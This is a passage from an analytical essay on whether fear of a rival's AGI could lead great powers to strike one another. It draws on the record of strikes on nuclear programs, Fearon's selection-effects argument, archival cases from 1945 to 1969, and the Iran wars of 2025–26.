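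North Korea in 1994 is a bigger problem for analysts who expect restraint than it first appears. Defense Secretary Perry later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the nuclear program, though the deal that followed meant they never had to. India came even closer to striking. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta that was called off at the last minute, and he thinks it would quite possibly have led to war with Pakistan. A list of completed strikes leaves out these near misses, which would probably have had the worst consequences.

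Selection can even make a real deterrent look useless. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains how this can happen in crises where one state threatens another and a third state warns the first not to attack. Earlier studies of such crises had reached opposite conclusions. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successful warnings in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed much of the same list, accepted only ten cases as genuine, and found at most two successes.

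Fearon's explanation is that a government expecting firm resistance will start a crisis only if it wants the prize badly enough to risk a fight, while governments looking for an easy gain stay out. The crises with the most credible defenders therefore also have the most determined challengers, and warnings are most likely to fail in those crises. By keeping the cases with credible threats, Lebow and Stein had unintentionally selected the ones in which threats work worst.

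Invented numbers make the effect easier to see.

| | Defender expected to be weak | Defender expected to be firm |
|---|---|---|
| Governments tempted to make a challenge | 100 | 100 |
| Governments that start a crisis | 60 | 10 |
| Governments that back down after a warning | 40 | 2 |
| Governments that attack | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of warnings within crises | 67% | 20% |

The firm defender suffers fewer than half as many attacks, but a researcher who looked only at crises would conclude that its warnings were less effective.

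Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria's threat to Serbia, though he apparently thought Russia was about as likely to fight as not. Russia's mobilization was a highly credible warning, but it failed. In 1903 Germany concluded that the United States would not object and used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela. American leaders sent a large fleet to the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, though historians still dispute whether Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. Both cases fit the theory well, but Fearon chose them as illustrations, and two decisions by one country are a modest test.

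Fearon's argument gives some support to each side in the AI case. He accepts that a credible threat may well keep most challengers from starting a crisis. If so, the absence of attacks on great powers is what we would expect from successful deterrence. But a government that did begin threatening a nuclear-armed rival over AGI would already have known about the rival's submarines, so a further warning might not change its mind, and the rival's nuclear weapons could be of little use once the crisis had begun.

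### What Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated

Fuhrmann and Kreps's data also have a selection problem, because they leave out nuclear-armed targets. A regression can estimate the effect of a factor only if that factor varies, so these data can't be used to estimate how a target's nuclear weapons affect the decision to attack. The sample excludes the Soviet plans against China in 1969, when China was already a nuclear power, and Libya's hope of bombing Dimona in revenge for Osirak. Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help with that raid, but neither showed much interest.

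Within those limits, the results support the explanation based on threat. Past fighting, autocracy and divergent interests all made an attack, or a serious plan for one, more likely. Fuhrmann illustrates the importance of past fighting with Algeria, which was hostile to Israel and may have wanted nuclear weapons. The two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

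Fuhrmann and Kreps reported a positive coefficient for violent conflict, 2.845 with a robust standard error of 1.006, meaning that past fighting goes with a higher chance of attack. The estimate is 2.83 times its standard error, which makes it significant at the 1 per cent level, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. In a logit model, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of 2.845 would multiply the odds of an attack by about 17, with a confidence interval from about 2 to about 120. The data are therefore good evidence that past fighting matters, but very poor evidence of the size of its effect.

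In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code. They obtained a coefficient of 2.844962, a robust standard error of 1.005768 and a p-value of 0.005. The rerun rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether the result would hold under a different model or in a new set of cases.

Sceptics care most about Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. Fear of condemnation did not deter them either, and Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences if a rival's bomb seems threatening enough. In their data, fear of the weapon explains attacks better than fear of the response. A sceptic can argue that if leaders who feared an Iraqi bomb were willing to disregard Iraqi retaliation, leaders who feared a rival's AGI more might disregard worse retaliation.

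That extension may not hold for threats of nuclear-scale retaliation, because no target in the data could make one. The result is also weaker than it sounds, because attacks are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. If the standard error for retaliation were about 1, like the one for violent conflict, a threat that cut the odds of attack by 80 per cent would still, more often than not, have shown no statistically significant effect. Fuhrmann describes several cases in which the likely consequences of attacking restrained a government, but notes that many of the same factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

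The way the data treat abandoned plans could also hide deterrence. A government counted as having seriously considered a strike if it asked another government for help or if a cabinet minister privately advocated one. A government that drew up a plan and dropped it for fear of retaliation is therefore still recorded as having considered attacking. Fear might stop many attacks at the last step without reducing the number of plans.

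Given these limits, sceptics can use the record to undermine any claim that governments are too cautious to attack when they expect retaliation, but it offers almost no guidance on whether governments would attack when they expect to lose cities.

### Iran as a test of cheapness

The strikes on Osirak and al Kibar had few bad consequences for the attacker. Iran is a better test, because analysts had warned for years that attacking it would have serious consequences. Fuhrmann wrote that American officials had to consider that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) mentioned a regional war and attacks by Iran's proxies as possible consequences.

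Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than media coverage implied. They argued that a history of violent conflict was "typically necessary" before one state attacked another's nuclear sites, and Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also thought bombing was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread its program over many sites and might have secret ones. They could point to only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought repeatedly.

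Israel attacked Iran thirteen years later. By then the two countries had exchanged direct strikes, in April and October 2024, so the condition about violent conflict no longer offered much reassurance. Israel had also killed the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran had long relied on to threaten Israeli cities. An attack had become less dangerous for Israel before it took place, which is the kind of selection sceptics describe. The number of sites did not protect Iran either, since Israel and the United States bombed several of them.

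Iran's retaliation in June 2025 was mild compared with the warnings. Its missiles killed about thirty people in Israel over twelve days, while Iran reported more than a thousand deaths of its own. It responded to the American raid by giving notice and then firing missiles at an air base in Qatar, which killed nobody, and it left the Strait of Hormuz open.

The campaign that began on 28 February 2026 went very differently. It killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, and President Trump said its purpose was to change the regime. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which led to the largest supply disruption in oil market history. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict was still unresolved in early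 December. The Pentagon estimated in November that the war had cost it $48.3 billion.

American deaths have been few for a war of this size, though the exact number is uncertain. The official count was 18 until the *Washington Post* reported in September that it might have left out at least four people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury*. The Pentagon has since revised the count. MilitarySpend's *Iran War Casualties* (2026), an online tracker, put American deaths at 21 to 23 and deaths on all sides at between 9,047 and 18,371 by 9 October. The upper total for all sides is about twice the lower one, so neither deserves much confidence. *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran Since the Conclusion of Operation* (Turse, 2026) reported in late September that American casualties had kept rising since the declared end of Operation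 Epic Fury, as the US called the opening campaign.

The attacks seriously damaged the nuclear program but did not settle its future. The June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the IAEA but never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

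Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is an even larger unknown. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began, and the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported. In the strike condition, s covers only durable success. The June 2025 strikes hardly qualify, since the attackers were bombing Iran again within nine months.

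The war of 2026 did serious harm to the attackers, unlike the American raid of June 2025, so sceptics can no longer say that every case in the record was easy for the attacker. But a leader's willingness to attack depends on the retaliation he expects. The governments that attacked in February 2026 had just seen Iran respond weakly to the previous campaign, and they may have expected a similar response. If so, the war is evidence that leaders can badly underestimate retaliation, and weaker evidence that they would knowingly accept so much of it. Washington did keep fighting after it knew how damaging the war was, which shows some tolerance for losses, although Iran's attacks on shipping in July also helped to restart the war.

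Even the full losses in the Iran case were far smaller than those a nuclear-armed rival could inflict. About two dozen American deaths, an oil shock and tens of billions of dollars are heavy losses for a president, but a single warhead on an American city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The Iran case shows that leaders have accepted heavier losses to stop a weapons program than earlier cases showed, but nothing close to those of a war with China.

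### The answer from theory and archives

Analysts who expect restraint can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it shows much danger. The 53 per cent figure for four opportunities is an upper bound, and the best estimate may be far lower. The last four American presidents have not bombed New Zealand, so the same formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent on the chance that the next one will. Nobody thinks the risk is close to that, because we know a good deal about New Zealand that the formula doesn't take into account.

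The clean record is also some evidence of low risk. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether the chance of attack is 1 per cent per opportunity or 30 per cent. The chance of four opportunities passing without an attack is 96 per cent under the low estimate and 24 per cent under the high one, so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the low estimate by four. An analyst who began at even odds would now think the low estimate 80 per cent likely to be right, and would put the chance of an attack at the next opportunity at about 7 per cent. That is far below the ceiling, though still high for an event that could start a nuclear war. The result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, which have to come from something other than these four cases.

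Theory and archives can help explain why states decided not to strike. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, a work on nuclear alarmism, describes historical research as a dialogue in which evidence informs theory and theory informs the reading of evidence. A statistical table records every decision not to strike as a zero, whatever the reason, but the documents behind that decision may contain casualty estimates, rejected plans and the objections that prevailed. If officials dropped a plan because they feared retaliation, the case supports the view that the expected harm from a strike restrains states. If they dropped it because they thought the rival's bomb would change little, the case gives much less reason to expect restraint over AGI.

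This answers the complaint about sample size well, and it makes the archival record of the great powers' own deliberations more important than any count of cases. But officials may write down the reasons that sound most responsible, memoirs like Bush's come from people with reputations to protect, and governments keep some plans secret.

Theory is also hard to rely on for reassurance, because the strike condition sets no fixed limit on the harm a leader should accept in order to strike. The acceptable harm rises with L. An analyst who uses the condition to make up for the missing cases therefore also needs a reason to think leaders will not come to see a rival's AGI as a loss large enough to justify a strike.

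## Why great powers considered striking each other after 1945 and held back

Between 1945 and 1969, leaders in Washington and Moscow considered attacking another great power's nuclear weapons, or the plants that made them, at least four times. The United States twice passed up the chance to strike before a rival had a usable nuclear arsenal. In 1962 it accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Officials left memos, minutes and memoirs that explain their choices, and some of their reasons would apply to a rival's AGI much better than others.

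| Reason for holding back | Term in the strike condition | Would it restrain a leader who greatly feared a rival's AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | r × D | Yes, unless the leader thought the averted loss was even larger |
| Doubt that the strike would work | s | Only if AI programs are hard to destroy |
| Missing intelligence about the targets | s | Only if AI programs are hard to find |
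| Refusal by allies or other governments | K | Perhaps, though a frightened leader might act alone |
| Moral objection | K, or no term at all if the leader would refuse at any price | Perhaps |
| Belief that they could live with the rival's weapons | q × L | No |

Officials usually gave several reasons at once, so a list of them is not enough to tell which ones mattered. A useful test is whether the decision would probably have changed without one reason if the others had remained.

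### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–55

Only the United States had atomic bombs until August 1949, and officials in Washington knew that the monopoly would end. The American lead remained large after that, but it was temporary. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this lead a "wasting asset" because it lost value every year the United States did not use it.

Most American advocates of preventive strikes were military officers. According to RAND, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, said in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. Orvil Anderson, later the first commandant of the Air War College, wanted the United States to warn any nation that threatened the peace and to send bombers if it persisted. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, a US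 Air Force thesis (Prebeck 1993), quotes an interview from the day of the Hiroshima bombing in which Anderson said that war should take "the form of a slap". In 1948 the Air War College's faculty and students concluded that attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons was the only sure way to make the United States safe.

Some prominent civilians agreed, including Winston Churchill. The historian Gentile notes that the idea spread widely but that American leaders often promoted it cryptically, because it clashed with the ideal of never striking first.

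Judging by the military's own figures, these plans had little chance of success. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. In December 1946 it had 30 bombers that could carry them, and the crews could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way missions. Planners had little to work from except prewar maps and wartime German intelligence.

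In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services, led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, estimated that an atomic offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. That advance was the retaliation that mattered before the Soviet Union had a bomb, so the D in the strike condition was already very large.

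Doubts about whether the attack would work probably did less to restrain President Truman than these figures suggest. Truman received no formal briefing on the size of the stockpile until April 1947, when he was shocked to learn that it was only a fraction of what he had thought. He had not encouraged the advocates of war even when he believed the stockpile was much larger. The Air Force generals among those advocates were some of the few people who knew how weak the force was, and they still argued for war.

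Calls for war grew louder after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, because American officials thought Moscow was behind the invasion. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly urged an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, sent Truman a plan that could have led to such an attack, and Truman dismissed it in a private note as "Top Secret malarky". The Air Force removed Anderson from his post after he told a newspaper he could destroy Russia's five "A-bomb nests in a week". When American officials asked their British counterparts about attacking the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War, the British did not support the idea.

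President Eisenhower took the question more seriously. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms competition might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. The following May, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. In June, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, and added that he had never raised the question facetiously. According to RAND, he almost certainly never came close to ordering an attack. In January 1955, he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

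By then Eisenhower had about 2,000 atomic weapons, against an estimated 190 to 426 on the Soviet side. But in February 1955 the Pentagon's weapons analysts reported that an all-out attack would kill 60 million people without high assurance of destroying the Soviet atomic force. They also thought the allies could probably not hold Central Europe for more than one or two months. Eisenhower believed that even after a victory, occupying the Soviet Union would be far beyond American resources. Dulles worried that American allies, who would be caught in the middle, might distance themselves from the United States.

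RAND nevertheless concludes that the main obstacle was moral. Secretary of State Dean Acheson called preventive war unthinkable, and the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, called the 1954 proposal abhorrent to most Americans. In a Gallup poll that year, 75 per cent of respondents rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage in bombs, and fewer than 14 per cent supported it.

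Neither president's moral objection ruled out a preemptive attack if the Soviet Union seemed about to strike. In 1956 Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs that he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Russian troops were moving against American forces. He was prepared to kill tens of millions of people if he thought war had begun, but he would not start a war based on a forecast. A similar objection might not stop leaders from attacking a rival's AI program if they came to see its last steps towards AGI as the start of an attack.

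This is still the best of the four cases for analysts who expect restraint, because American leaders held back even though they thought the stakes were high. NSC-68, the policy paper Truman approved in 1950, described the issue as the survival of civilization itself, yet it rejected preventive war. Truman and Eisenhower thought they had an alternative in containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion through alliances and the threat of retaliation. In terms of the strike condition, they put L very high but thought containment could keep q down.

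### The United States and China, 1960–64

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. He thought Mao Zedong might be harder to deter than the Soviet leaders. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese nuclear plants.

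*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how Kennedy's government responded to China's nuclear program. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the Chiefs called overt military force unrealistic. They thought China might well retaliate and the fighting might spread if the United States acted alone, but that Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese retreat.

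Kennedy therefore looked for help in Moscow. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was there to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

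Planning went on without the Soviets. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos to destroy the plants. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far without being shot down, and he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

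American intelligence was worse than the planners knew. CIA analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they had identified at Baotou. The Baotou plant actually processed uranium, and the bomb's material came from a plant at Lanzhou that American officials thought was unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou running. On 15 October 1964, CIA scientists predicted a Chinese test within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day, and the Americans did not learn that it used uranium until they analysed the debris.

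Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the most careful study of whether an attack was worthwhile. He completed it in April 1964 and warned that the United States might not have found all the targets and that China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He expected even a successful attack to delay China's nuclear program by only four or five years. Two of his colleagues later asked whether an American strike would encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear plants.

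Johnson also thought an attack would gain little. In an earlier study he had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while China could do little to the United States. He expected Beijing to stay cautious. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, State Department analysts understood that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. The research did change minds, and Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that if China was going to be cautious, there was less reason to attack. But other obstacles remained even for officials who rejected the research, so the title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) overstates its influence.

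Henry Rowan of the Defense Department thought Johnson was far too optimistic. In September 1964 he pointed out that the Soviet arsenal had also started small, and he called the long-term implications of a Chinese one "horrendous". He proposed a limited conventional attack on two key plants, which he hoped would delay the program by two to five years. Johnson replied that one attack would not be enough.

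On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, and Johnson agreed. They remained open to joining the Soviet Union in "preventive military action." Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the Chinese program over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and did not want a war with China.

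RAND considers the lack of Soviet cooperation the greatest obstacle to an attack, and Burr and Richelson think Dobrynin's answer effectively settled the argument. Soviet agreement would have made an attack more likely, but the advisers needed it partly because they thought the danger too small to justify acting without it. If they had all shared Kennedy's view that a Chinese bomb was intolerable, Moscow's refusal might not have stopped them.

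This case therefore supports the sceptics more than the analysts who expect restraint. China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the officials who looked most closely thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Kennedy and Bundy thought the danger was much greater than the State Department did, but Kennedy died before Robert Johnson finished the study of an attack. Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done in September 1964, but despite his fears he had ordered only plans and approaches to Moscow.

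### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear facilities. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March, and more clashes had followed that summer. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of nuclear weapons, some of which could probably have reached Soviet cities in Asia.

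There is much less evidence about the Soviet debate than about the American ones. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use enormous nuclear bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. According to Shevchenko, a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, answered that one or two bombs would not defeat such a large country and that the Soviet Union would face an endless war against a huge population. If the story is right, Ogarkov doubted that a strike would succeed and feared conventional retaliation. But Shevchenko heard the story from colleagues, and Grechko's supposed plan went far beyond a raid on nuclear plants.

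American opposition may also have mattered. In September, Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. But the journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

Historians disagree about whether Moscow intended to attack. Fuhrmann thinks it seriously considered it, and Prebeck describes the two countries as on the brink of a preventive war. Burr and Richelson leave the question open. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), interprets the threats mainly as pressure on Beijing to negotiate. If he is right, the threats worked, since the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September and border talks began in October.

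If Moscow was bluffing when it threatened to strike China in 1969, there was no decision to hold back, and the case provides no evidence about what restrains leaders. If the threat was serious, China's small arsenal may have been enough to deter a superpower, which would strongly support analysts who expect restraint. Without better access to Soviet records, neither those analysts nor their critics should put much weight on the case.

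### The missiles in Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet troops' construction of launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba. Attacking the sites would have killed Soviet soldiers, though it would not have struck the Soviet homeland or a weapons program. American leaders had to decide how much risk of nuclear war they would accept to stop a rival from improving its position.

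The military danger from Soviet missiles in Cuba was modest. The missiles would have had ranges of about 1,000 and 2,200 nautical miles, enough to hit most of the United States, but the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage there with other weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the missiles would not significantly change the strategic balance. Kennedy and his advisers still concluded that they had to get the missiles out, even at some risk of nuclear war. They feared that doing nothing would outrage American voters shortly before an election and convince Khrushchev that he could push the United States around elsewhere, above all in Berlin.

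Kennedy and his advisers expected to have about a week before the first missile sites in Cuba were ready. The Joint Chiefs pressed for air strikes. A limited attack on the sites appealed to many of the advisers at first, but it lost favour as they learned more about it. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, told Kennedy that it might destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. A Soviet commander might fire the rest rather than lose them. A wider bombing campaign could also leave some missiles intact. Only an invasion could guarantee that none remained, but it might have led the Soviets to attack Berlin, where their conventional forces had the advantage.

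The less likely a strike was to succeed (a lower s), therefore, the more retaliation the Americans had to fear (a higher r), because any missile they missed could hit an American city. The link would be weaker for AI because a surviving data centre cannot launch a warhead, although the country that owns it might still launch one.

Moral objections also had some influence. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and later recalled that the advisers spent more time on the morality of striking first than on any other question. He belonged to the group and his account of it is flattering, and most of its members remained ready to bomb Cuba if other measures failed.

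Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down and left him to decide whether to shoot first. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. But he had also threatened to attack if the Soviet missiles stayed.

A Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October. Soviet forces there also seem to have had short-range nuclear weapons that American officials did not know about, and historians still dispute whether local commanders had permission to use them against an invasion.

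Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would have gone all the way to war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. A one-in-three chance of 500 units of damage, the figure in the earlier worked case, gives an expected harm of about 167, slightly more than the 155 that made a strike look absurd. A leader who refused any expected harm above 50 could not have accepted those odds.

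The comparison is rough. Kennedy gave the estimate after the crisis, and by "war" he may not have meant a full nuclear exchange. The Soviet Union could do much less damage to the United States in 1962 than Russia or China could today. Kennedy also thought that backing down would risk a later war over Berlin. But sceptics need only show that an American president knowingly accepted a substantial risk of nuclear war over a deployment that his own defense secretary thought made little military difference, and the case supports that well.

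Analysts who expect restraint can point out that Kennedy chose the least violent option that might work and then made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. He would have been more likely to bomb if the Air Force could have guaranteed to destroy every missile, though he would still have had to worry about a Soviet move against Berlin.

### Which reasons decided the cases

The ratings below are judgments about how much each reason contributed to the decision not to strike. Some readers of the same documents would rate several of the reasons differently.

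| | Soviet Union, 1945–55 | China, 1960–64 | China, 1969 | Cuba, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Strong, mainly because of the Soviet army in Europe | Moderate | Probably strong | Strong |
| Doubt that the strike would work | Weak at first, strong by 1955 | Strong | Reported in one memoir | Strong |
| Missing intelligence | Moderate | Moderate | Unknown | Moderate |
| Refusal by allies or other governments | Moderate | Strong | Possibly strong | Weak |
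| Moral objection | Strong | Weak | No evidence | Moderate |
| Belief that they could live with the rival's weapons | Moderate, because of containment | Strong | Unknown | Weak |

Fear of some kind of retaliation contributed to restraint every time, as we would expect if states hold back when a strike would do them too much harm. But second-strike capability cannot explain two of the most important decisions, not to attack the Soviet Union before 1949 and not to attack China before October 1964, because neither country could yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons of its own.

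That correction does not necessarily weaken the case for restraint. If Washington held back from attacking a rival that could not destroy American cities, it should be even more reluctant to attack one that can. This argument holds as long as the other reasons for restraint still apply, and in a crisis over AGI several might not.

The clearest example is Robert Johnson's argument that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, which depended on China remaining far weaker for many years. A government that expected a rival's AGI to bring a decisive advantage would assume the opposite.

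A temporary delay would also be worth more in a race to AGI. In 1964, a setback of four or five years seemed too small a gain to justify attacking China, because China would have built the bomb anyway and the United States already had one. But a country that was a year behind in the race to AGI might think a two-year delay was enough to win, so it could consider an attack that only delayed its rival a complete success.

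The Soviet case is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because the American leaders who rejected preventive war had a large nuclear lead and thought civilization was at stake. It is good evidence that great fear alone does not make a government attack. But Truman and Eisenhower could wait because they expected deterrence to keep working after the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. A leader who believed that a rival's AGI would soon make nuclear deterrence useless would not have that option. None of the leaders in these four cases believed anything similar about the weapons they decided not to attack.

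## Preventive wars between great powers before 1945 and attacks on nuclear-armed states since

No state has bombed a great power's nuclear program except during a war already under way. But great powers have gone to war with each other because they feared decline. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, and Germany went to war with Russia and France in 1914. Each time, some leaders expected their rival to be much stronger within a few years. A forecast about AI based on these wars will be much more pessimistic than one based on the Osirak strike.

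Strikes on nuclear programs are in one way a misleading sample of preventive attacks, because a single raid can stop a power shift only if the shift depends on a few buildings. No single raid could have stopped the growth of Russia's railways or America's shipyards, so a state that feared them had to fight the whole country or accept decline.

### Three wars begun from fear of decline

Japan and Russia were rivals for control of Korea and Manchuria. Levy's *Preventive War* says Tokyo was worried by 1904 that Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base on the Yellow Sea. Russia's army was much larger than Japan's, but most of it was in Europe. Russia would be able to move troops east much faster once it closed the railway's remaining gap at Lake Baikal.

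Japanese commanders did not expect an easy victory. Kaneko Kentarō, whom the government sent to the United States to win public sympathy, recalled that General Kodama Gentarō rated the army's chances at about even and that the navy minister expected to lose half the fleet. Japan won, but about 80,000 of its men died.

Historians still argue about how much the railway mattered. Japan also wanted Korea, and it had spent months offering to recognize Russia's position in Manchuria in return for a free hand in Korea. Fear of the railway explains the timing of Japan's attack in February 1904 better than it explains its dispute with Russia.

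According to Levy, German generals in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that by 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernizing its railways, they might no longer be able to win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still mobilizing, and faster Russian trains would ruin that plan.

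The chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". He was not confident that it would be short, and in late July 1914 he warned the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, that it would destroy the civilization of almost all of Europe for decades. Within days he still pressed for mobilization.

The German historian Fritz Fischer denied that this was a preventive war. He thought Germany wanted to dominate Europe, and he reserved the term for an attack on a state that really intended to start a war within a few years. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), calls that definition self-serving, because it made Fischer's case for German guilt easier to prove. Levy argues that the preventive motive depends on what the attacker fears, whether or not the fear is justified. The historian Volker Berghahn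 writes that Germany's ruling elites feared chaos at home as well as defeat abroad.

Japan's decision in 1941 is the hardest of the three to explain as a cool calculation. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. The Japanese navy had enough fuel for about two years at most. Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet had 70 per cent of the American fleet's tonnage in late 1941 but would have only 30 per cent by 1944.

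Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence about what would happen after that. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and then hold out until the Americans tired of the war and negotiated.

The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose account Levy summarizes, calls Japan's 1941 attack on the United States a desperate preventive war. He argues that Japan's leaders expected trade restrictions to leave them steadily weaker and chose war as the lesser of two evils. But they faced decline partly because they refused to give up their conquests. Washington imposed the oil embargo in response to Japan's expansion, and it would probably have resumed sales if Japan had withdrawn from China and Indochina.

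These governments all expected the country they attacked to fight back, whereas Syria did not retaliate in 2007. In the strike condition, r was therefore close to 1 in all three cases. These wars fill a gap in the record of strikes on nuclear programs by showing that frightened leaders have knowingly accepted enormous losses and poor odds.

Those leaders could hope that victory would make them safe. Japan, for example, could protect its coast by destroying Russia's fleet. An American or Chinese leader today could not expect such a victory to bring safety, because the other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

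These wars also began over other places, including Korea, Serbia and South-East Asia. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Even if neither the United States nor China bombs the other's data centres, fear of falling behind in AI could lead them to fight.

### What the systematic studies found

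Case studies of famous wars can't show how often fear of decline leads to war, because they leave out the declining states that stayed at peace. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century.

Levy prefers to treat prevention as a motive that contributes to wars rather than as a type of war. In the 1987 article he argues that the motive is stronger the faster a state expects to decline, the further behind it expects to end up and the more likely it thinks a later war is. The motive is also stronger when the state thinks it can win now with acceptable losses. These conditions resemble L, q, s and K in the strike condition. Levy adds that leaders' appetite for risk, their insecurity at home and the army's political influence also matter. In the later commentary he writes that he can think of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

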